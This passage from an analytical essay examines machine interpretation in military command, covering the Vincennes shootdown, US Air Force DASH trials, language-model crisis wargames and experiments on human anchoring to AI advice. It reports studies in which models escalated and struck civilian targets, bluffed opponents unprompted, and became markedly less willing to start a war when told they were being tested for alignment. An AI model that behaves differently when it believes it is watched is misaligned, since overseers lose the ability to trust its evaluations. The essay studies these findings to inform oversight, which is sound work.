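Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew overrode accurate information, but that information was an altitude reading. The machine had not given the crew a correct identification that they could have rejected.

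The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because he thought that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile in the time he had. If Crowe is right, the guidance about tracks from Iran shaped the decision more than anyone in the ship's control room did.

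The crew's mistake also spread well beyond the ship. The ship's situation report contradicted its data tapes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

People on the Vincennes formed a view early, on very little evidence, and under stress they made everything they learned afterwards fit it. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject data that do not fit a story they have already accepted. A person's early interpretation can therefore anchor later judgment just as a machine's might, and a crew under fire may be especially unlikely to revise it.

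Rogers did not read the evidence for himself, so the case is weaker evidence about commanders who do. He received a finished interpretation from people he trusted, which is roughly what the critics fear he would now get from software. The more useful safeguard would have been for somebody to compare the spoken report with the altitude on the nearest console. Crowe suggested that the Navy look at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, a small piece of machine interpretation that might have saved the aircraft.

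One disaster cannot show how often crews make such mistakes, because nobody formally investigates the cases where an officer checks the altitude and lets an airliner pass.

### A staff officer and a model

The argument from continuity treats a model as a new kind of staff officer, but a commander can question an officer about how he knows something. Montgomery could ask a major how he knew where the forward patrols were, and the major could admit that he had not reached them. Wood and colleagues describe a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which the company says will also clarify its outputs when users ask in plain English. But a language model's explanation of why a detector labelled something a launcher may have little to do with how the detector reached that label. Still, being able to question an officer helps only if someone does it. Rogers's adviser sat beside him, yet the wrong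 altitude went uncorrected.

An officer also holds rank and answers for the assessment, which gives him a reason to be careful but can also tempt him to tell superiors what they want to hear. The consequences can be light in practice. According to the Department of Defense report, Crist censured one officer over the Vincennes case, Crowe recommended against the censure, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Still, an officer can at least be reprimanded. A model has no career to lose, so any such pressure has to fall on the people who build, buy or rely on it, whose legal responsibility is a separate question.

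Errors may also spread differently when headquarters share a model. In an invented example, five headquarters each have a 10% chance of missing a new kind of decoy. If they all use the same model, they may all miss it together, which is much less likely if their staffs make independent errors. The average error rate is 10% in both cases, so it is not enough to compare staffs with a model.

| | Average number of headquarters fooled | Chance that all five are fooled |
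|---|---|---|
| Five staffs that err independently | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| Five staffs with half of each one's errors in common | 0.5 | About 5% |
| One model that errs identically everywhere | 0.5 | 10% |

All three arrangements are equally accurate on average. But if the staffs err independently, at least one will almost certainly notice the decoy and can warn the others. With a single model, everyone misses it one time in ten. Real headquarters would do a little better than the bottom row, since their sensors and settings differ and some officers would look for themselves.

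Staffs, however, do not err independently. They attend the same schools, read the same doctrine and want to please the same superiors. Moltke's system depended on officers who had learned to think alike. In the middle row, all five staffs share a blind spot in 5% of cases, and each also makes mistakes of its own in about 5% of the rest. A joint failure is then half as likely as it is with one model, rather than ten thousand times less likely, as it would be if the staffs' errors were independent. So the case against a common model depends heavily on how much staffs really differ, and the invented figures are no evidence of that.

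The Vietnam War suggests that an entire army can rely on a misleading measure. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts how American forces came to judge progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to satisfy their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured the enemy's determination. RUSI predicts that software will be biased towards things that can be counted. That bias could entrench this kind of mistake. Digitised targeting may also exclude insights that would make an institution question its goals (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

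Yet Gallitelli also cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Nearly all had doubts that the reports did not show. A superior who distrusted the figures could have sent someone to ask these officers what they thought, much as Napoleon sent aides to collect rumours. If every headquarters took its count from one model and nobody looked at the evidence behind it, a superior might find no such doubts.

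## How good machine readings of a battlefield are

The three views disagree about whether a machine should interpret the evidence before a person does. Supporters of decision support would let software go first wherever it finds more than people do and makes fewer mistakes. People who think commanders have never interpreted first mainly need to know whether the software does better than the staff it replaces. Accuracy figures are less likely to satisfy the critics of machine framing, who worry about things the software has no category for, because tests rarely count those. Still, poor accuracy would weaken the supporters' case, and accuracy much better than people's would make the critics' position harder to defend.

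There are decent figures on how well software plans a strike on a known target, but very few on how well it works out what an enemy is trying to do.

### The Air Force trials

The best figures come from a series of US Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force ran three of them in 2025. In each trial, software companies and a team of military coders spend about two weeks in Las Vegas working on programs for one small part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Officers who do that job try the programs in simulated combat and tell the coders what is wrong with them.

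| | DASH-1, April | DASH-2, July | DASH-3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Say which actions towards an object are possible, permissible and desirable | Choose the best weapon system for an identified target | Plan a sequence of actions to solve a stated problem |
| Speed with software | Seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
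| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Errors | Similar to people's | Similar to people's | 97% of the best system's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

In DASH-1, which had the simplest design, crews first fought a scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software, according to the Air Force's own account (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the unaided run came first. Starting half the crews with the software would have shown how much.

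DASH-2 produced the most quoted result, but accounts of that result differ. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team behind the trial, was less impressed. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives his example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Both accounts could be true, since people make mistakes too, but subtle mistakes take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

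The software was much faster than people at writing plans, but how much faster depends on the measure. People wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, which makes it about 400 times faster per plan. But a commander carries out only one plan, so the total wait for the set is probably more relevant, and it was about 120 times shorter. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave a sixteen-fold figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, without explaining how he had measured it.

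The number of options matters more for interpretation than the speed at which they are generated. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, though Ohlund says a single fix would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options contains about 90 invalid ones. No officer is going to read 300 options in the middle of a battle, so officers need to know how many of the top five or ten are sound. The published figures cover only the output as a whole.

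The strongest result for the machines comes from DASH-3. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans met the same standard.

That comparison sets the best machine against people in general, and a fairer one would also have included the best human crew. Picking the highest of several scores inflates the winner's, even if the competitors are equally good. If seven tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time and judges looked at 20 plans from each, the top tool would score about 91% on average by luck alone. An 11-point effect cannot explain a gap of 49 points, so the winning tool very likely did plan better than the crews. But Henley gives no scores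 for the other tools, and a headquarters that bought one of those might get much worse plans.

Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked, and they forgot or misremembered parts of them. The 48% may therefore reflect how well people memorised the documents as much as how well they planned. But people in real wars are also tired and face unfamiliar problems, so software that does not forget the tables is useful.

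The winning company's staff had also interpreted the briefing package for the program before the timing began. They had put all the data into one format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the program could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as new reports arrived, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how quickly they could do it.

### What the trials scored

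The software in these trials suggested responses to problems that someone else had already described. In DASH-2 the problem was an identified target. In DASH-3 crews had to reroute aircraft whose base was damaged, or protect a Navy ship adrift. The task closest to interpretation involved a strange electromagnetic signal, but crews only had to plan how to gather intelligence on it, which is easier than working out what the enemy was using it for.

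A good DASH-2 tool could have shown Captain Shevchenko within seconds which weapon would best destroy an artillery staging point. Its answer would have received the same score if the vehicles in the column had only stopped for fuel, because the scoring started after someone had decided what they were and did not test that decision.

The Air Force has started to test earlier parts of the work. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a larger experiment in May 2026 in which three programs ran in sequence. The first analysed incoming information to "identify and categorize potential entities", the second matched forces to them, and the third wrote COAs. This is much closer to machine-first interpretation, since a mistake by the first program would affect the other two. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team could now do five or six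 taskings in the time one used to take. The early results concern speed and do not yet show how often the first program got the entities wrong. Ohlund said the analysis was still going on.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers another trial in July 2026 and quotes Ohlund as saying that the series is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more informative but harder to mark. Judges can use a missile table to check whether a weapon reaches its target, but two competent judges may disagree about which plan is valid against an ambiguous enemy, and the scores will partly reflect whose opinion the organisers adopted.

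### Language models in invented crises

Researchers have run more tests of language models on work that resembles interpretation, mostly in imaginary international crises, and the results are not reassuring. But in most of these tests the model says what it would do, and a reckless choice can come from misreading the situation or from reading it correctly and weighing the risks badly. The scores usually don't distinguish between these two causes.

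The early studies found that language models tended to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, played military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones and rarely chose nuclear or other violent actions, though most of the models did so at least once. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, and better reasoning did not remove these problems.

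These experiments lack a human baseline, so a model that escalates in a game designed around an invasion may be doing what generals would do. The 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues is more useful here because it put language models and national security experts through the same US-China crisis. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their answers a lot when the scenario was framed differently, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Unlike aggression, failing to tell opponents apart is a failure of interpretation. A model that expects a cautious enemy and a reckless one to behave alike would be a poor guide to why an enemy column has halted.

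Any model in a 2024 study is now old, though, and Payne's February 2026 review of the field mentions no repeat of the comparison with newer ones. His own experiment suggests that a repeat might produce a different result. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence in the prediction, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the game replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, and only that model knew the change was an accident.

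This is a fairly good imitation of the commander's problem of inferring intent from behaviour. The models reasoned at length about what their rivals believed, and they bluffed without being told to. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly. The reasoning and bluffing are some evidence against the claim that language models can't form explanations of an opponent's behaviour at all, which was one of the arguments for leaving judgment to people. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are good, because the opponents were also language models, and a model that predicts other models very well might still misread a human commander.

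The results also depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. A headquarters that had tested the two models only in open-ended crises would have picked the one that did worse under time pressure, when its staff would most want help.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play nations at war in 90 simulations set in three regions to see which targets they chose. All three models chose some civilian targets, with Llama averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. They also chose strikes with more civilian harm as the crises went on, with the average simulated casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall does not claim that these off-the-shelf models predict how systems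 adapted for military use would behave. The difference between them is still a warning for any headquarters whose software supplier might change the underlying model, because two models that look interchangeable in a demonstration can differ almost fourfold in how often they strike civilian targets.

### One sentence in the prompt

The largest recent test measured how much small changes in wording matter across 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, told each model that it led a country deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. He gave it forecasts on five points, each either low or high, and asked it to rate its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. Each model answered all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated them with a sentence added at the top saying that the model was being tested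 for alignment with human values, which produced 12,800 answers in total.

With the extra sentence, average willingness to fight fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered. The table gives the size of each forecast's effect, in standard deviations of the scores. A high chance of success and high domestic support made the models more willing to fight, and the other three forecasts made them less willing.

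| Forecast set to "high" | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mostly because the other factors had less effect than before. The effect of civilian victims rose only from 0.81 to 0.88, which is small enough to be chance.

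This makes a model harder for a headquarters to test. If officers tell a model that they are checking its values, it may behave differently than it would on operations, so they should test it with the prompts they will use there.

Chupilkin acknowledges that his task was much simpler than staff work. It had no operational context, and the model received ready-made forecasts. The results therefore show that wording can change how a model weighs facts, but they don't show how often it changes a model's assessment of what the facts are. Newer models have also come out since, and they may react more or less strongly to the sentence.

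The summaries that officers read are a separate problem, which none of these crisis studies examined. A summary can overstate how sure its sources were, as the hypothetical one about rocket artillery did. It can also keep every expression of doubt but change the emphasis by putting the launchers in the first sentence and a fuel tanker in the last. Neither change adds a false fact, so a check for hallucinations would miss both. The DASH-3 organisers observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out these distortions.

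A small study could test this. Researchers could take a few hundred exercise reports whose writers had marked how sure they were, have both staff officers and models summarise them, and count how often the summaries raised, lowered or omitted the stated certainty. The study would need the human summaries for comparison because officers exaggerate too. Until somebody publishes such a comparison with current models and military reports, claims that machine summaries are more or less slanted than human ones are mostly guesses.

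### An enemy who knows the categories

All the DASH figures come from simulations, and the accounts of them do not mention an enemy trying to fool the software, as a real enemy would.

Deception exploits a general weakness of machine learning. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that models are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from the ones they trained on. A model that has learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Nobody changed their habits to defeat those models, but an enemy at war has every reason to do so once the other side has come to rely on the old ones.

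The invented detector from earlier shows what this could do. At its stricter threshold, it found 70 of the sector's 100 launchers, and 78% of its alerts were right. Suppose the enemy puts out 100 decoys that the detector treats as launchers, then hides the real launchers under nets that halve the detector's chance of finding them.

| | True alerts | Decoy alerts | Other false alerts | Chance that an alert is a launcher |
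|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 70 | 0 | about 20 | 78% |
| 100 decoys | 70 | 70 | about 20 | 44% |
| 100 decoys and nets | 35 | 70 | about 20 | 28% |

If decoys are the only change, the detector still catches 70% of launchers and flags only 0.2% of ordinary vehicles, as it did in testing. But more than half of its alerts are now wrong, and a headquarters could not tell this from the test scores, which would be unchanged.

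Decoys also fool people, and it isn't clear that they fool machines more. A wooden decoy launcher gives off no heat and sends no radio traffic, so software that combines data from several sensors might expose a fake that would deceive an analyst looking at one photograph. The enemy would then have to spend more to fake the heat and radio traffic too. Software can also compare a suspicious launcher with every picture of the same field from the past month, which few analysts have time to do.

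A machine detector's consistency is a disadvantage because an enemy who obtains the detector, or one like it, can test decoys in advance until one works, then expect it to fool every headquarters that uses the same model. He cannot rehearse against a particular analyst in this way. Updating the model would spoil his preparation, but only if somebody noticed that it needed updating. He can also exploit the model's categories. If he knows that the software is designed to detect launchers, he can carry rockets on a vehicle that it classifies as a civilian truck.

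Deception about purpose is even harder to detect. Payne's models could send false signals about their planned actions, but their game separated signals from actions and described both in words. On a real battlefield, a feint is itself an action. Every sensor may correctly report troops crossing a river, yet an analyst or a machine would be wrong to conclude that the main attack has begun. Better detection does not prevent this error, and may make the feint more convincing by reporting it faster and in more detail.

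Some uncertainty will remain whatever anyone builds. Probasco and her co-authors compare the enemy's next move to a coin toss or a game of rock, paper, scissors. Enough tosses will show that a coin is fair, but not how it will land next. An enemy commander may not have decided yet, or may change his mind when he sees the response. In such a case the best possible reading is a set of probabilities, so a system that reports two possible moves is better than one that confidently predicts a single move.

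### Where the machine should go first

The case for letting the machine go first varies a great deal by task.

| Task | How machines compare with people |
|---|---|
| Searching footage that nobody would otherwise watch | Better, since the alternative is no reading at all |
| Matching weapons to a known target | Much faster, with similar error rates |
| Planning a response to a stated problem | Much faster; the best tool made far fewer errors than stressed crews on unfamiliar problems |
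| Choosing how far to escalate | More aggressive than experts in 2024; no such comparison for the newer models tested since |
| Telling one opponent from another | Poor in 2024; newer models reason about opponents in detail, but against other models |
| Summarising reports without changing their emphasis or certainty | Not measured in these studies |
| Seeing through deception | Not measured in these studies |

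The supporters' strong results mostly concern work that comes after the disputed interpretation. Someone could accept every DASH figure and still want a person to decide what the plans are for before software writes them. The gaps in the table don't help the critics much either, because missing scores don't show that people do these tasks well, and the crew of the Vincennes did them badly.

Measuring how well machines read an enemy's intentions is difficult but not impossible, since exercises already contain the answer. The officer who plays the enemy knows what he means to do. He could write it down at set times and seal it, while a staff and a model each stated how likely they thought the possible explanations were. Judges would then open the envelopes. They should score confidence as well as correctness, and a standard way to do this is the Brier score:

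penalty = (p − x)²

The penalty for each reading is (p − x)², where p is the probability that a staff or model gives to an explanation, and x is 1 if the explanation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a staff and a model each pick the right explanation 80% of the time. The staff gives its pick a probability of 80% every time, so its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The model assigns 95% every time, so its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or about 0.18. The model scores worse because it is overconfident, which also gives the commander almost no reason to look again when it is wrong.

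## Whether seeing the machine's reading first changes human judgment

A machine's overconfidence does harm only if people act on it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on when people follow a machine's advice, mostly with doctors or volunteers recruited online. The researchers look for three kinds of error. Anchoring means keeping later judgments too close to a first estimate. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice. If the critics of machine framing are right, people who see the machine's reading first should anchor on it and show more automation bias than people who look at the evidence first.

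In principle the order should make no difference. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model a person with an AI adviser as someone who combines prior expectations, the evidence and the machine's answer. For a vehicle that is either a launcher or an ordinary truck, their model comes to:

odds of a launcher = (prior odds)^γ × (evidence ratio)^α × (machine ratio)^β

The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the footage would be with a launcher than with a truck, and the machine ratio is the same comparison for the machine's label. A perfect reasoner gives the prior odds, the evidence ratio and the machine ratio an exponent of 1 each, while someone who anchors on the machine gives the machine ratio an exponent, β, above 1. Suppose the prior odds are even, the footage favours a truck by three to one, and the machine's label is "launcher", which is twice as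 likely to appear for a launcher as for a truck. The perfect reasoner puts the odds of a launcher at 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and says truck. An anchored officer with β at 2 puts them at 1/3 × 2² = 4/3 and says launcher.

Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order, so a perfect reasoner would reach the same answer whether the machine's reading or the footage came first. If two groups in an experiment see the same things in a different order and reach different answers, at least one of them is weighing something badly. But this assumes that both groups notice the same details in the footage, and someone who has already read "launcher" may never look at the corner of the picture that suggests a truck.

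### Radiologists and forty X-rays

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Eleven of the radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. A finding counted as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

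| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in reporting at the flag threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on findings that radiologists seldom dispute | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on the same findings | 62% | 66% |
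| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The clearest sign of anchoring is the jump in reporting at the threshold. A finding that scores 59% and one that scores 61% should look much alike on the X-ray, but only the second gets a triangle. If radiologists report the second far more often, the triangle is probably the reason. Reporting rose at the threshold by 24 percentage points in the machine-first group and 11 in the human-first group.

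The 11-point jump among the human-first radiologists is odd, because they had not seen any triangles when they made their diagnoses and later added only 47 findings that the AI had flagged. Most of the jump probably comes from fitting a simple curve to untidy data. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect. A cruder comparison of findings just above and just below the threshold also gives 13 points, with a rise of 28 points in one group and 15 in the other. An engineer who lowers the threshold from 60% to 55% therefore changes what some experts report seeing, as well as how many alerts they receive.

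The value of the human-first order depends on how often the AI is wrong. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, it raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, the AI was right 94% of the time. At that rate, the machine-first group would be about 1.6 points more accurate. But these accuracy gaps are uncertain. The standard errors on the 62% and the 66% are two and four points, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, while commanders would treat some mistakes as worse than others.

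Judging first had its own drawback, because the human-first radiologists seem to have anchored on their own readings instead of the AI's. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, about 5% of the cases in which the two disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. When they had reported something the AI had not flagged, they were also less likely than the machine-first group to want a colleague's opinion (6% against 11%).

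*The Devil's Advocate*, which draws on an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, suggests why experts may stick to their first judgment when advice comes later. Late advice invites direct comparison with what the expert has already said, and senior experts may feel that a contradiction threatens their standing. A colonel who has just told his staff what he thinks may react the same way.

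Two results should reassure people who want a human reading first. The radiologists averaged a little over three minutes per image in either order, so making a provisional diagnosis added no measurable time. The anchoring also almost disappeared for critical findings, the ones that need immediate care. Machine-first radiologists reported 67% of the critical findings that the AI flagged, and human-first radiologists reported 65%. For the AI's other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues think radiologists may have examined the critical findings more carefully. They chose to analyze critical findings separately after seeing the results, so this analysis needs repeating. Radiologists also know in advance which findings are dangerous, whereas an officer may learn that a symbol matters only after somebody has interpreted it.

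The study provides little evidence about launchers that a detector fails to mark. When the AI failed to flag a finding that was present, the machine-first group missed it 27% of the time and the human-first group 25%, which is practically the same. But the screen listed all 33 findings and prompted participants to assess each one, while a battlefield map doesn't prompt an officer to check a wood where the detector found nothing.

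### Judging first does not always protect the judgment

Experiments on lay people have mostly favoured judging first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reviews two of them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and swap the dish for a similar one with less. When the AI was wrong, people who had already made their own choice did better and followed it less often than those who had not, though some in both groups still followed it. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and those who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. Fogliato and colleagues describe that gain as marginal, and found no effect of order in an earlier experiment of their own with a similar set-up.

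Green and Chen also found that people followed the algorithm more readily when it rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. A machine's reading seems to influence people more when it matches what they already expect. Headquarters staff expecting an attack may therefore accept "preparing to fire" more readily than "stopped for fuel".

Agudo and colleagues' own experiments are more of a problem for supporters of judging first. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed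 the AI's.

| Participants who were right | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Answer with the AI's wrong verdict on the screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Own judgment in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

The 29-point gap in the top row compares people who had seen a wrong verdict from the AI with people who had not yet seen one, so it shows the harm done by a wrong verdict rather than the benefit of judging first. The middle row is a fairer test of the order because everyone in it had seen the verdict, and the nine-point gap there could be due to chance. People who judged first lost 23 points once they saw the AI's verdict, so having formed their own view did not stop them from abandoning it.

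Only 25 of the 150 adopted the machine's wrong answer, while 67 chose "medium". A bad machine reading may therefore make people hesitate more often than obey, and in battle hesitation can be just as harmful. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, again found that seeing the AI's verdict influenced people's judgment. When the witnesses' evidence suggested innocence but the AI's verdict was guilty, people who had seen the verdict rated the defendant's guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not.

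Results with doctors were more encouraging. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians think aloud while making diagnoses with AI advice from the start, with advice after an initial diagnosis, or with no advice. In the study, physicians diagnosed best when the advice came after an initial diagnosis and worst without it. Those who judged first reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

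That last finding is the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists, who hardly used the contradictions. One likely explanation is that the physicians engaged with the AI's reasoning, while the radiologists got a score and a triangle. A score like "61%" gives an expert who has already reached a view little to argue with. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift.

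The problem may be less that people see the machine's reading first than that the reading includes a conclusion. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three answers, but not which one the AI had chosen. The second group made better decisions and was less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, though it also missed slightly more of the AI's correct answers. A battlefield display designed this way would show the evidence for and against an object being a launcher, a decoy or a fuel truck without choosing among them, although the machine would still have selected those three possibilities.

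### Time pressure

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people rely less on an AI's prediction when they have more time. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether school students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction, which they saw from the start. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases in which a person with some practice could notice the mistake. People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per student and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

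Everyone in that experiment saw the AI's prediction, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from weaker anchoring and how much from having longer to think. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since fifteen more seconds kept people from following roughly one false prediction in five. The targeting expert who used Maven had 45 seconds for each target, longer than anybody in the experiment, but drone footage of a wood is much harder to take in than ten facts about a student.

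In a follow-up, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten when it was high. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. People rejected more of the AI's low-confidence mistakes when they could see its confidence, but a scheme like this gives them the least time to catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

Professionals under time pressure behave in a similar way. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. Researchers often measure the pull of such advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

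w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually move about 30% of the way towards advice. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own initial estimate. The AI's influence grew when the experts had to hurry.

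The AI improved the pathologists' accuracy overall, although about half of its estimates contained substantial errors. In 7% of the assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been on the right side of an important clinical threshold ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. Hurrying did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

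Some of that 7% may have causes other than the AI. The experts never repeated the task without it, and people who estimate the same thing twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers. Still, studies of military staff could usefully copy Rosbach and colleagues' method, which shows what an expert would have said alone without leaving that judgment fresh in the expert's mind when the AI's figure appears.

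### Plans, targets and teams

A 1994 study by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy comes closer to staff work. Airline pilots replanned flights around bad weather using different versions of a planning tool. When the tool proposed a poor route at the outset, pilots were more likely to choose it than when they had to work out a route themselves. The early suggestion seemed to affect how they assessed the weather as well as which route they picked. This is the pattern the critics describe, though the pilots were choosing between routes rather than working out what an opponent wanted.

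In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested people on a simulated command-and-control task, matching friendly units to enemy targets. Reliable automation made them faster. When the automation failed, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. This supports the advice Parasuraman and his colleagues gave in 2000 to automate information more freely than decisions. But the information in the simulation was simple and checkable, such as distances between units. A label such as "artillery staging point" is also information in their sense, but it can't be checked by measurement.

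Most of these experiments tested people working alone, but a headquarters works as a team. The exception most relevant to military staffs is *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD that reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams that got the algorithm's advice early made better decisions because they adopted more of it. They also put less effort into working out together what was driving the outcomes. In the second experiment, early advice led to worse results for the teams that had a poor algorithm.

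This finding is probably more worrying for commanders than any finding about individual anchoring. While the algorithm works well, the team's scores rise and nobody notices that its members understand the problem less well. People notice only when the algorithm fails, which in a war is likely to happen when the enemy does something new.

Early help can take the form of information rather than a verdict. *It Depends on the Timing* describes an online experiment in which teams developed a new product while a chatbot gave them information critical to the decision, in either the first or the second half of the discussion. The teams that got it in the first half made better decisions. The chatbot supplied a fact, much as Pfaff's model did when it flagged that some vehicles stood oddly far apart, and the teams still had to decide how to interpret it.

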